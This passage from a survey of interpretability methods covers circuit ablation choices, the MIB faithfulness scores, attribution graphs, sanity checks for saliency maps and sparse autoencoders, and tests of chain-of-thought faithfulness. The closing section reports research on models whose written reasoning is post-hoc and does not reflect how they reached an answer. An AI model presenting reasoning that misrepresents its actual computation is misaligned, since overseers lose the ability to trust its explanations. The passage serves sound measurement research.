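One connection in this network runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only for the position of each character in the string. Those positions are the same for every string of a given length, so nothing changes when researchers replace the connection's value with its value from another string of the same length. By that test, the connection isn't part of the circuit. But replacing the value with zero removes the position information and makes the network fail, so under this second test the connection is part of the circuit.

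An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer while testing three automatic search methods that used resampling, and none of the methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the answer, all three recovered it perfectly. (They had also adapted two of the methods to work on single connections.)

So even knowing the program completely does not determine a single correct circuit. For GPT-2, a circuit tested with zero ablation would have to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while one tested with mean ablation needs only the part that chooses between the names. Miller and colleagues don't claim that either method is better in general, but they ask researchers to state which task they expect the circuit to perform.

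### Doing the task or matching the model

Wang and colleagues describe faithfulness as the circuit's ability to perform the task as well as the whole model. This wording combines two standards, performance (how well the circuit does the task) and fidelity (how closely the circuit matches the model). Fidelity requires the circuit to reproduce the model's mistakes as well.

Suppose a model completes 80 of 100 prompts correctly. One circuit completes all 100 correctly, so its answers differ from the model's on 20. Another gives the same answers as the model on all 100, including the 20 mistakes. The first circuit is better at completing names, but only the second is faithful to the model's behaviour on these prompts.

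Published figures for GPT-2 small's reliability on the task measure the whole model, not the circuit, and they depend on the prompts and the scoring. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report 92% when the model has to produce the correct name as its next word.

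MIB stands for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for both standards, sometimes within one study, and they replace it with two scores. Both start from the ratio

f = (circuit − fully ablated model) ÷ (full model − fully ablated model)

where each term is a logit difference. An f of 1 means that the circuit's preference is as strong as the model's. Search methods can produce circuits of any size, so the benchmark computes f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plots it against size. It then takes two areas:

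- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **Circuit-model distance (CMD)** is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

If a method's circuits have an f of 1 at nearly every size, its CPR is about 1 and its CMD is about 0. If another method's circuits have an f of 1.2, its CPR is about 1.2 and its CMD is about 0.2. The second method scores higher on performance but lower on fidelity. In GPT-2, a method could raise its CPR by leaving out the negative name-mover heads, which lower the score of the correct name. To get a low CMD, it would have to include them.

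The table shows some of the results for CMD on GPT-2's name task. The last column comes from a different, small network with a known circuit. It gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it.

| Search method | CMD on GPT-2 (0 is best) | AUC on known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores for connections | 0.75 | 0.44 |
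| Ablating each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fast estimate, values from an altered prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Fast estimate, average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |

All the methods beat the random control on CMD, but the method with the best CMD was worse than random at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this slow method may have done worse because it used fewer examples. The fast estimate with average values had a much worse CMD than its counterpart but was slightly better at finding the known circuit. The benchmark computes CMD with values from altered prompts, which favours searches that use the same values, as Miller and colleagues would predict.

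CMD comes closer than CPR to measuring fidelity, but it still covers only part of the model's behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition based on the benchmark, describes CMD as comparing how strongly the circuit and the model prefer the correct answer. A circuit could match the model in the strength of that preference and still give different scores to all the other words.

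Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, use a more direct measure, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different outputs. This circuit error can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, and it counts a circuit's improvements on the model as errors. In the example with 100 prompts, the circuit error would be 20% for the circuit that never makes a mistake and zero for the one that copies the model's mistakes.

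### Different circuits for the same task

A high fidelity score doesn't show that a circuit is the only good one. Méloux and colleagues ran automatic searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2, a larger model from Meta, for name completion and two other tasks. They repeated each search on 100 random resamplings of the example prompts and compared the resulting circuits by

Jaccard index = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

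The average was 0.56, which means that two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. On average, the circuits' output also differed from the model's on 44% of prompts. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an index of 0.80. Changing the search settings could change them far more. On one task, a circuit found with one set of settings had an overlap of only 0.09 with a typical circuit found with the other settings.

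Part of the problem lies in the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of single connections in GPT-2 exactly, the effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. The fast estimates that most searches use varied even more. Méloux and colleagues suggest an index of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks formal guarantees that small changes to the examples won't change the circuit. Neither a high index nor such a guarantee would ensure fidelity, since a search could return the same wrong circuit every time.

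Two circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia language models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by outputting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers grouped words by how common they were and repeated each search three times. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by the circuits for most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

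The researchers also trained small networks to use two different rules and confirmed by direct ablation that the rules relied on different parts. Their method detected this difference, so it can find separate mechanisms when they exist. This makes the main result more convincing, although it covers only whole heads and blocks and might miss differences within them.

They also found that the type of ablation mattered. Keeping every outgoing connection of each part in a circuit, instead of only those the search had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For Wang's circuit, however, Miller and colleagues found that the stricter test on single connections gave higher scores. The two studies used different measures, but the contrast suggests that no simple correction would convert one kind of score into the other.

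Other evidence points to different mechanisms. Wu and colleagues varied the sentence template instead of the words and found that GPT-2 small's circuits for matching verbs to subjects fell into two groups with almost no overlap. They conclude that a single circuit for a whole task may not exist. Most of their evidence concerns the circuits' structure, which Bayat Makou and colleagues consider insufficient. But Wu and colleagues also found evidence of a difference in function, though only from one pair of prompts. A circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt favoured singular verbs when applied to the other.

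*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the method, including the ablation, the metric and the size limit. Its circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42. But their functions agreed hardly more than they would by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement). This seems to contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, who kept the search method fixed, but both results could be correct. The toy model shows that different ablations can require different circuits, so we should expect more disagreement when a study varies the ablation than when it varies only the words.

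### Checks on attribution graphs

Whole attention heads are crude units because one head can have many unrelated uses. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a finer method, developed at Anthropic, in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate a model's feed-forward blocks with a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. They then substitute these features for the blocks to build a replacement model. An attribution graph shows how the features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

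The largest replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Every match was therefore a correct answer, so the figure doesn't measure whether the replacement reproduces the original's mistakes.

For each graph, they add correction terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original. The outputs then match exactly, but only because the corrections force them to, so the match is not evidence of fidelity. Two other scores measure how much of the graph depends on the corrections, which nobody can interpret:

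- **The completeness score** is the share of the inputs to important parts of the graph that comes from interpretable features and not from corrections. (It is unrelated to the completeness test of Wang and colleagues.)
- **The replacement score** is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt without starting at a correction.

One representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. An older version of the method scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because one correction anywhere along a path breaks the explanation. The graphs are too large to read, so the researchers usually cut the number of features to about a tenth, which lowers the completeness score by about 20%.

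These scores describe the graph, so Ameisen and colleagues also intervened on the original model. They disabled features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put the effects in the right order. But their method makes a feature's direct effects almost certain to agree with the graph, so the indirect effects are the informative part of such tests. In a broader test, they made the same change to both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence for short chains of influence than for long ones.

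The method also holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so a graph can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph attributes the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits the key step of finding the word that followed "Aunt" before. A graph of GPT-2's name task would probably have the same gap. The S-inhibition heads work by changing attention patterns, so the graph could trace the answer back to "Mary" without showing how the model ruled out "John".

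## Explanations of networks with random parts

An attribution graph consists of features that a trained tool has extracted from a model, so the graph can be no better than those features. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against, but researchers can run a random control, in which they replace what the network or the tool has learned with random numbers.

Suppose the hospital replaces every weight in its tag-reading network with a random number. The network can no longer detect pneumonia or tags. If the heatmap tool still highlights the lungs, the highlight must come from the image or from the tool itself, so the same highlight on the trained network would be no evidence that the network uses the lungs. Similarly, a high interpretability score is no evidence of what a trained network has learned if the score stays high when the network has learned nothing.

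### Saliency maps of scrambled classifiers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on the heatmaps of image classifiers, also called saliency maps. Most of the maps they tested start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. For each method, they went as follows:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
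2. Randomise the weights of the layer nearest the output and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original by the rank correlation of their pixels, which is about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Randomising single layers while leaving the rest intact gave similar results. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

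| Method | How it scores the image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small change in each pixel | Passes |
| GradCAM | Gradient for the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions | Passes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up as the image changes from a blank to its real values | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Fails |
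| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Fails |

Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map even when all the trained weights had been replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using a network.

In a second test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images, because the labels contained no pattern to learn. Their gradient and GradCAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit in an image.

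For the mixed methods, the result depended on whether the comparison took account of plus and minus signs. An invented image with six pixels shows why:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input, trained network | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Gradient × input, random network | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is 0. Ignoring the signs raises it to 0.5, because both maps are zero wherever the image is blank, and more blank pixels would raise it further. In the real experiment, the signed correlation dropped to zero almost immediately as the weights of Inception v3 were randomized. But someone looking at such a map sees mostly the image, and the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized.

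### What a failed test means

Researchers can alter a method so that it passes these checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a modified version of gradient × input that is much more sensitive to random weights. For a network trained on randomised data, the original method still showed the outline of a handwritten 3, which disappeared with the modified version. But a map of pure noise would also pass, and passing doesn't show that a map would expose a shortcut such as the metal tag.

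Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question whether a saliency method is faulty when it produces similar maps for a trained network and a random one. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond to it, as a trained network should, and both maps may be correct. Photographs with one centred object could have the same problem.

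They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should single out something that a random one would not. In one task, the bottom half was missing from half of the digits, and the network had to detect which ones. In another, some images had a rectangle or a circle next to the digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy. In a third, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. For the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both.

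Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the model. They conclude that guided backpropagation doesn't ignore it, and that the test may be too weak to distinguish between the methods people use. Their evidence is example maps judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues warned against, though the difference between marking one photograph and marking two is easy to see. But on ordinary photographs, a user still can't tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything. It seems best to treat a failure as a result about a method on a particular task.

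### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders raise the same doubts for language models. While a model processes a token, each layer holds a list of numbers, x, that represents the token in its context. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers, and single numbers rarely have a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores far more features than it has numbers. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible lists, and only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions:

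z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder (W_enc and b_enc) turns x into a much longer list, z, of feature activities, and the function f sets most of them to zero. The decoder (W_dec and b_dec) multiplies the direction of each active feature by its activity and adds up the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both to minimise

loss = average of (|x − x̂|² + λ × sum of the activities in z)

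so λ sets how heavily activity counts against accurate reconstruction.

Suppose x is (2, 1). An autoencoder could write it as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), with two active features, or as 2.24 × (0.89, 0.45), with one. Both reconstructions are exact apart from rounding, but the activities add up to 3 in the first case and 2.24 in the second, so the loss is lower with the single feature. If the model stores two separate features here, the decomposition with the lower loss is the wrong one.

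Newer designs control activity in other ways. TopK keeps only the most active features for each input, up to a fixed number. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold that each feature must exceed, and Matryoshka learns smaller sets of features nested inside larger ones.

Researchers usually judge the result by four scores. One is explained variance, which measures reconstruction using the same R² as for surrogate models, with x as the target.

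In automated interpretability, a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of the feature, such as "sentiment terms". A second model uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate it. Half of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.

Sparse probing picks the feature whose activity differs most between two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how well a simple classifier can tell the classes apart using that feature alone. Random guessing again scores 0.5.

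The RAVEL test measures causal editing by replacing some of the feature activities for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit meets these two requirements. Of the four measures, only this one involves changing the model's behaviour, so the others could be high for features that the model never uses.

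### Features in random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on random versions of the same models. In one version, they redrew every weight at random but kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomised the rest. They also used the models as they were before training. As a control that should fail, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, even when a token was repeated.

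To score 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model read texts with certain words marked and judged from a feature's description whether the marked words activated the feature. In many settings, trained and random models scored about the same, while the noise control scored near chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained versions, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

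A random network can produce describable features because it treats each word consistently. If a feature is active only on the word "bank", a language model will describe it correctly, and the description will be true of the random network. The score is then accurate but irrelevant to learning. To detect such features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens:

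entropy = −sum over tokens of p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of the feature's activity that falls on a token. A feature active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models it tended to stay lower, so their features remained tied to one or a few tokens. High entropy isn't proof of learning either, since the noise control had high entropy throughout.

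Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks give such tidy features. Language may already be sparse, because most words and topics are rare, and random layers may largely preserve that sparsity. Random layers may also create sparse structure themselves. Toy models in their paper make both explanations plausible but do not settle the question. An earlier study of chess models found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones, so the result may not extend beyond language.

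### Recovering 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They first tested whether autoencoders can find features known to exist. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made artificial data by adding about 20 of them at a time, each with a random strength. They gave every autoencoder the right number of features and the right number to keep active. They counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

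| Design | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71 when features differed in frequency, which is closer to real language. TopK recovered roughly 1,400 true features and the others fewer than 300, so explained variance did not reflect the difference. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 at an explained variance of about 0.67. Because the 3,200 directions share only 100 dimensions, many wrong combinations come close to any given x.

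TopK's near-perfect result shows that the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the strict limit TopK applies to every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark whose features are correlated, as real ones probably are. The failures therefore come from particular designs and data, not from sparse autoencoders in general.

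### Autoencoders with frozen parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three constrained kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature are random, but the directions and activation thresholds can adapt.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

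They trained each kind on 500 million tokens. These are the results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

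The paper's summary reports that constrained versions nearly matched the fully trained autoencoder on three scores: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72, and 0.73 against 0.72. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the other two from the soft-frozen one, and no single constrained version came that close on all three. Over three repeats in three layers of two models, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing.

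The constrained versions also learn a good deal, since in each of them either the encoder or the decoder trains freely, or nearly so. Even the soft-frozen directions can partly match true features. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of being able to match an arbitrary true feature exactly, but this doesn't rule out partial matches.

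The tests also included tighter limits. At a required similarity of 0.95, a direction that matches one feature can have a similarity of only about 0.31 with a second, perpendicular feature. The probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Partial matching can't easily explain scores that change so little, so the main criticism of these scores still holds.

An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it fails to move Paris to Japan, for example, but leaves every other fact alone. One frozen version on Llama 3 8B had an explained variance of 0 and did no better than chance in sparse probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. If 0.5 is the real baseline, the frozen decoder's score of 0.55 on Gemma represents only about a quarter of the fully trained version's gain, so the two hardly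 match. The soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.73 still matches that of the fully trained version.

On real models, TopK's constrained versions were competitive too. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK succeeded on artificial data because the set-up was simple. That doesn't follow, because if the scores don't distinguish learned features from random ones, they can't show that TopK failed to find the real ones. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three constrained versions and report the gap on each score.

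### Noise in the benchmarks

A small gap between trained and random features is hard to interpret if the score itself varies from run to run. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, and calculated how far apart two single runs must be before the difference is probably real:

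smallest reliable difference = 3.93 × standard deviation of the five runs

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version of the sparse probing test. The 0.03 gap between the frozen decoder and the fully trained version is below the 0.035 figure for that test. Their averages over three repeats should vary less than single runs, but the near-tie may still be partly due to the test's low sensitivity. The larger version of the test might distinguish the two.

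Two other tests in the collection did much worse. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, for instance a set in which every doctor is male. It then disables the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation disables the features for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether only the classifier for that category loses accuracy. When the tests disabled 500 features, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

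Chanin also used artificial data with 16,384 known features. On the bias test, an ideal autoencoder built from the true features ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 features disabled, the rank correlation between test scores and the true quality of the features was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score lower. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of about zero at its standard setting. Sparse probing tracked true quality, with correlations of up to 0.87. However, its easiest tasks were too easy, since almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 on them while the average similarity between learned and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

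### Scores that fall for untrained autoencoders

Some newer scores do pass a random control. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used image models and photographs that people had labelled with concepts, such as "striped belly" for birds. For each concept, they searched for up to three features that together were active on the images with that label. MATCHScore is the average F1 of these matches. Crothers and colleagues also used F1 for their text classifiers.

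A feature could match a concept by accident, for example because striped birds tend to sit on similar branches. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a plain belly changed to a striped one, and computed

TAPAScore = average change in the added concept's features − average change in the removed concept's features

Each change is 1 if the features switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 otherwise. If the "striped" features switch on in 60% of pairs, the "plain" features switch off in 50%, and neither ever changes in the opposite direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

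MATCHScore fell clearly and TAPAScore dropped almost to zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activity. An older measure, the similarity of the images that activate a feature, barely changed. Another, how well an autoencoder preserves which images are neighbours, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for trained ones.

An untrained autoencoder with more features has more chances of an accidental match, so Klotz and colleagues correct MATCHScore for size by subtracting the untrained autoencoder's score. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. For TopK on the bird images, larger autoencoders matched more concepts but responded less to the edited pictures.

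This control is easier to beat than the one for language models, because its autoencoder is wholly untrained rather than having a single frozen part. The scores also measure agreement with human labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude from a test of faithfulness, so a feature for something nobody had labelled would not raise the score. A high TAPAScore is good evidence that a feature responds to stripes, but not that the image model uses stripes for anything.

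### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for the number that would be positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this result with explanations of random networks, and proposes that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against stated alternatives.

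The simplest alternative is that the score comes from a network with random weights. A researcher applies the same method to B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only if none of them matches the trained network.

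The paper applies this to probes, simple classifiers used to read information from a network's internal activity. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of BERT, but none did significantly better than probes of the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, significantly beat those of the random versions only in the middle layers. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison therefore isolates what the trained layers add.

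The choice of alternative therefore matters. In a test on Pythia, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, compared with 0.38 after the random layers. Probes on the final trained layers did significantly better than those on the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond its embeddings. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned any geography.

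A random control can't decide between two explanations that both fit the trained network. For this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. The quality of an explanation is then

expected error = average over questions of the difference between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

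and the result is unambiguous only if one allowed explanation has the lowest error. Suppose two internal parts, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If the only question is what the network outputs for each input, a circuit with A alone, a circuit with B alone and a circuit with both are all perfect. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. Now add the question of what happens when a researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0. Forcing B rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way, and only the full circuit is left.

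In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. Under the proposal, researchers could still choose questions that suit their favourite explanation, but they would have to disclose the choice. If several explanations remained tied, they would report all of them instead of only the one their method happened to find. This would considerably change circuit research, where repeated searches on the same model often return different circuits.

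## Written reasoning in language models

Researchers get heatmaps, circuits and features by applying tools to a network, but a language model can also write an explanation itself, called a chain of thought, by setting out steps before answering. Models usually do better on hard questions when they write one. A chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it can be convincing without being faithful, because training rewards a model for producing good text, not for describing its own computation correctly.

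A chain of thought, unlike a heatmap, can be part of the computation as well as an explanation of it. Each word the model writes becomes input for the next one, so a model may need the text to reach its answer. Researchers can test this by removing or altering the text and checking whether the answer changes, much as others test word scores.

### Four ways to alter the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a language model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, with an average length of four sentences, and altered them in four ways:

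- **Early answering:** cut the text off after each sentence and ask for the answer.
- **Adding mistakes:** replace one sentence with a wrong version, let the model continue from there, and ask for the answer.
- **Filler tokens:** replace the whole text with rows of dots.
- **Paraphrasing:** reword the beginning and let the model continue.

The dots test whether a model benefits only from the extra computing steps that a longer text allows, and they did not improve accuracy. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries hidden information, and it left accuracy almost unchanged. Neither possibility seems to explain why reasoning helped this model.

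Early answering and added mistakes test for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its answer is already settled. The chain of thought changed the answer to more than 60% of algebra problems, but to fewer than 10% of the questions in three science sets. The score for each set is the area over a curve, much like the AOPC score for masked words. A higher score means the answer depends more on the chain of thought.

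| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Early-answering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| Common misconceptions | 59% | 63% | 0.11 |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Completing a text | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Elementary science | 82% | 84% | 0.07 |
| School science, harder | 88% | 90% | 0.05 |
| School science, easier | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

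Lanham and colleagues point out that the score has little to do with how much the reasoning helps. On logic questions, reasoning added only one percentage point of accuracy, yet logic has the second-highest score. A model's accuracy without reasoning predicts the score almost perfectly. They suggest that a model relies more on the written reasoning when it can't do the task without it.

### Larger models and unchanged answers

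To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that needs less computation: how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They treat a high share of matching answers as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On six of those seven, it did so more often than models of any other size, including smaller ones.

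They found a similar pattern in addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, where answers stayed the same more often in larger models and on easier problems. They concluded that anyone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

That would be an unwelcome trade-off between fidelity and reliability, but the measure builds some of it in. Two correct answers to the same question are the same answer. If a model gets a share a of the questions right without reasoning and a share b right with it, then

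share of unchanged answers ≥ a + b − 1

On the easier school science questions, this gives 0.96 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.92, so at least 92% of the answers had to stay the same, whatever the chains of thought contained. For the algebra problems, the result is negative, so accuracy sets no minimum on the share of answers that stay the same.

Written reasoning can be accurate even if removing it doesn't change the model's answer. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 internally in two steps, then writes down the same two steps. It would answer 42 with or without the text, and the text would be accurate. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning that isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful. They had no separate way to find out what the model computed, so they present each test as ruling out one kind of failure.

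### Correcting for favourite letters

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of sizes with three families of public models. Llama 2 has 7 to 70 billion weights, FLAN-T5 and its relative FLAN-UL2 have 77 million to 20 billion, and Pythia DPO has 70 million to 2.8 billion. They wrote the original measure as

unfaithfulness = questions with the same answer with and without reasoning ÷ all questions

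For Llama 2, unfaithfulness mostly rose with size from the smallest model upwards, so 13 billion was not a general turning point. For Pythia DPO, it was very high in the smallest models, lowest at around a billion weights and slightly higher after that, which resembles the original V shape. (FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend. Its 77-million and 11.3-billion versions have identical results on both sets of school science questions, to two decimal places, which looks like an error in the table.)

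The Pythia models were mostly guessing, however, and the smallest one gave the same letter almost every time. On one of the eight question sets, which always lists the correct answer first, it scored 100% without a chain of thought, but only 26% after the researchers shuffled the options. A model that always answers "A" will also answer "A" after writing a chain of thought, so it gets the worst possible score for unfaithfulness whatever it writes.

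Bentham and colleagues therefore asked each question twice without reasoning, with the options in a different order the second time, and computed

letter repetition = questions with the same letter both times ÷ all questions

corrected unfaithfulness = unfaithfulness ÷ letter repetition

Two hypothetical models illustrate the effect of the correction. The letter model always answers "A". The content model chooses an answer by its content, regardless of position, and gives the same answer with and without reasoning on 80% of questions. When four options are randomly reordered, its chosen answer keeps the same letter a quarter of the time.

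| | Letter model | Content model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Letter repetition | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Corrected unfaithfulness | 1.00 | 3.20 |

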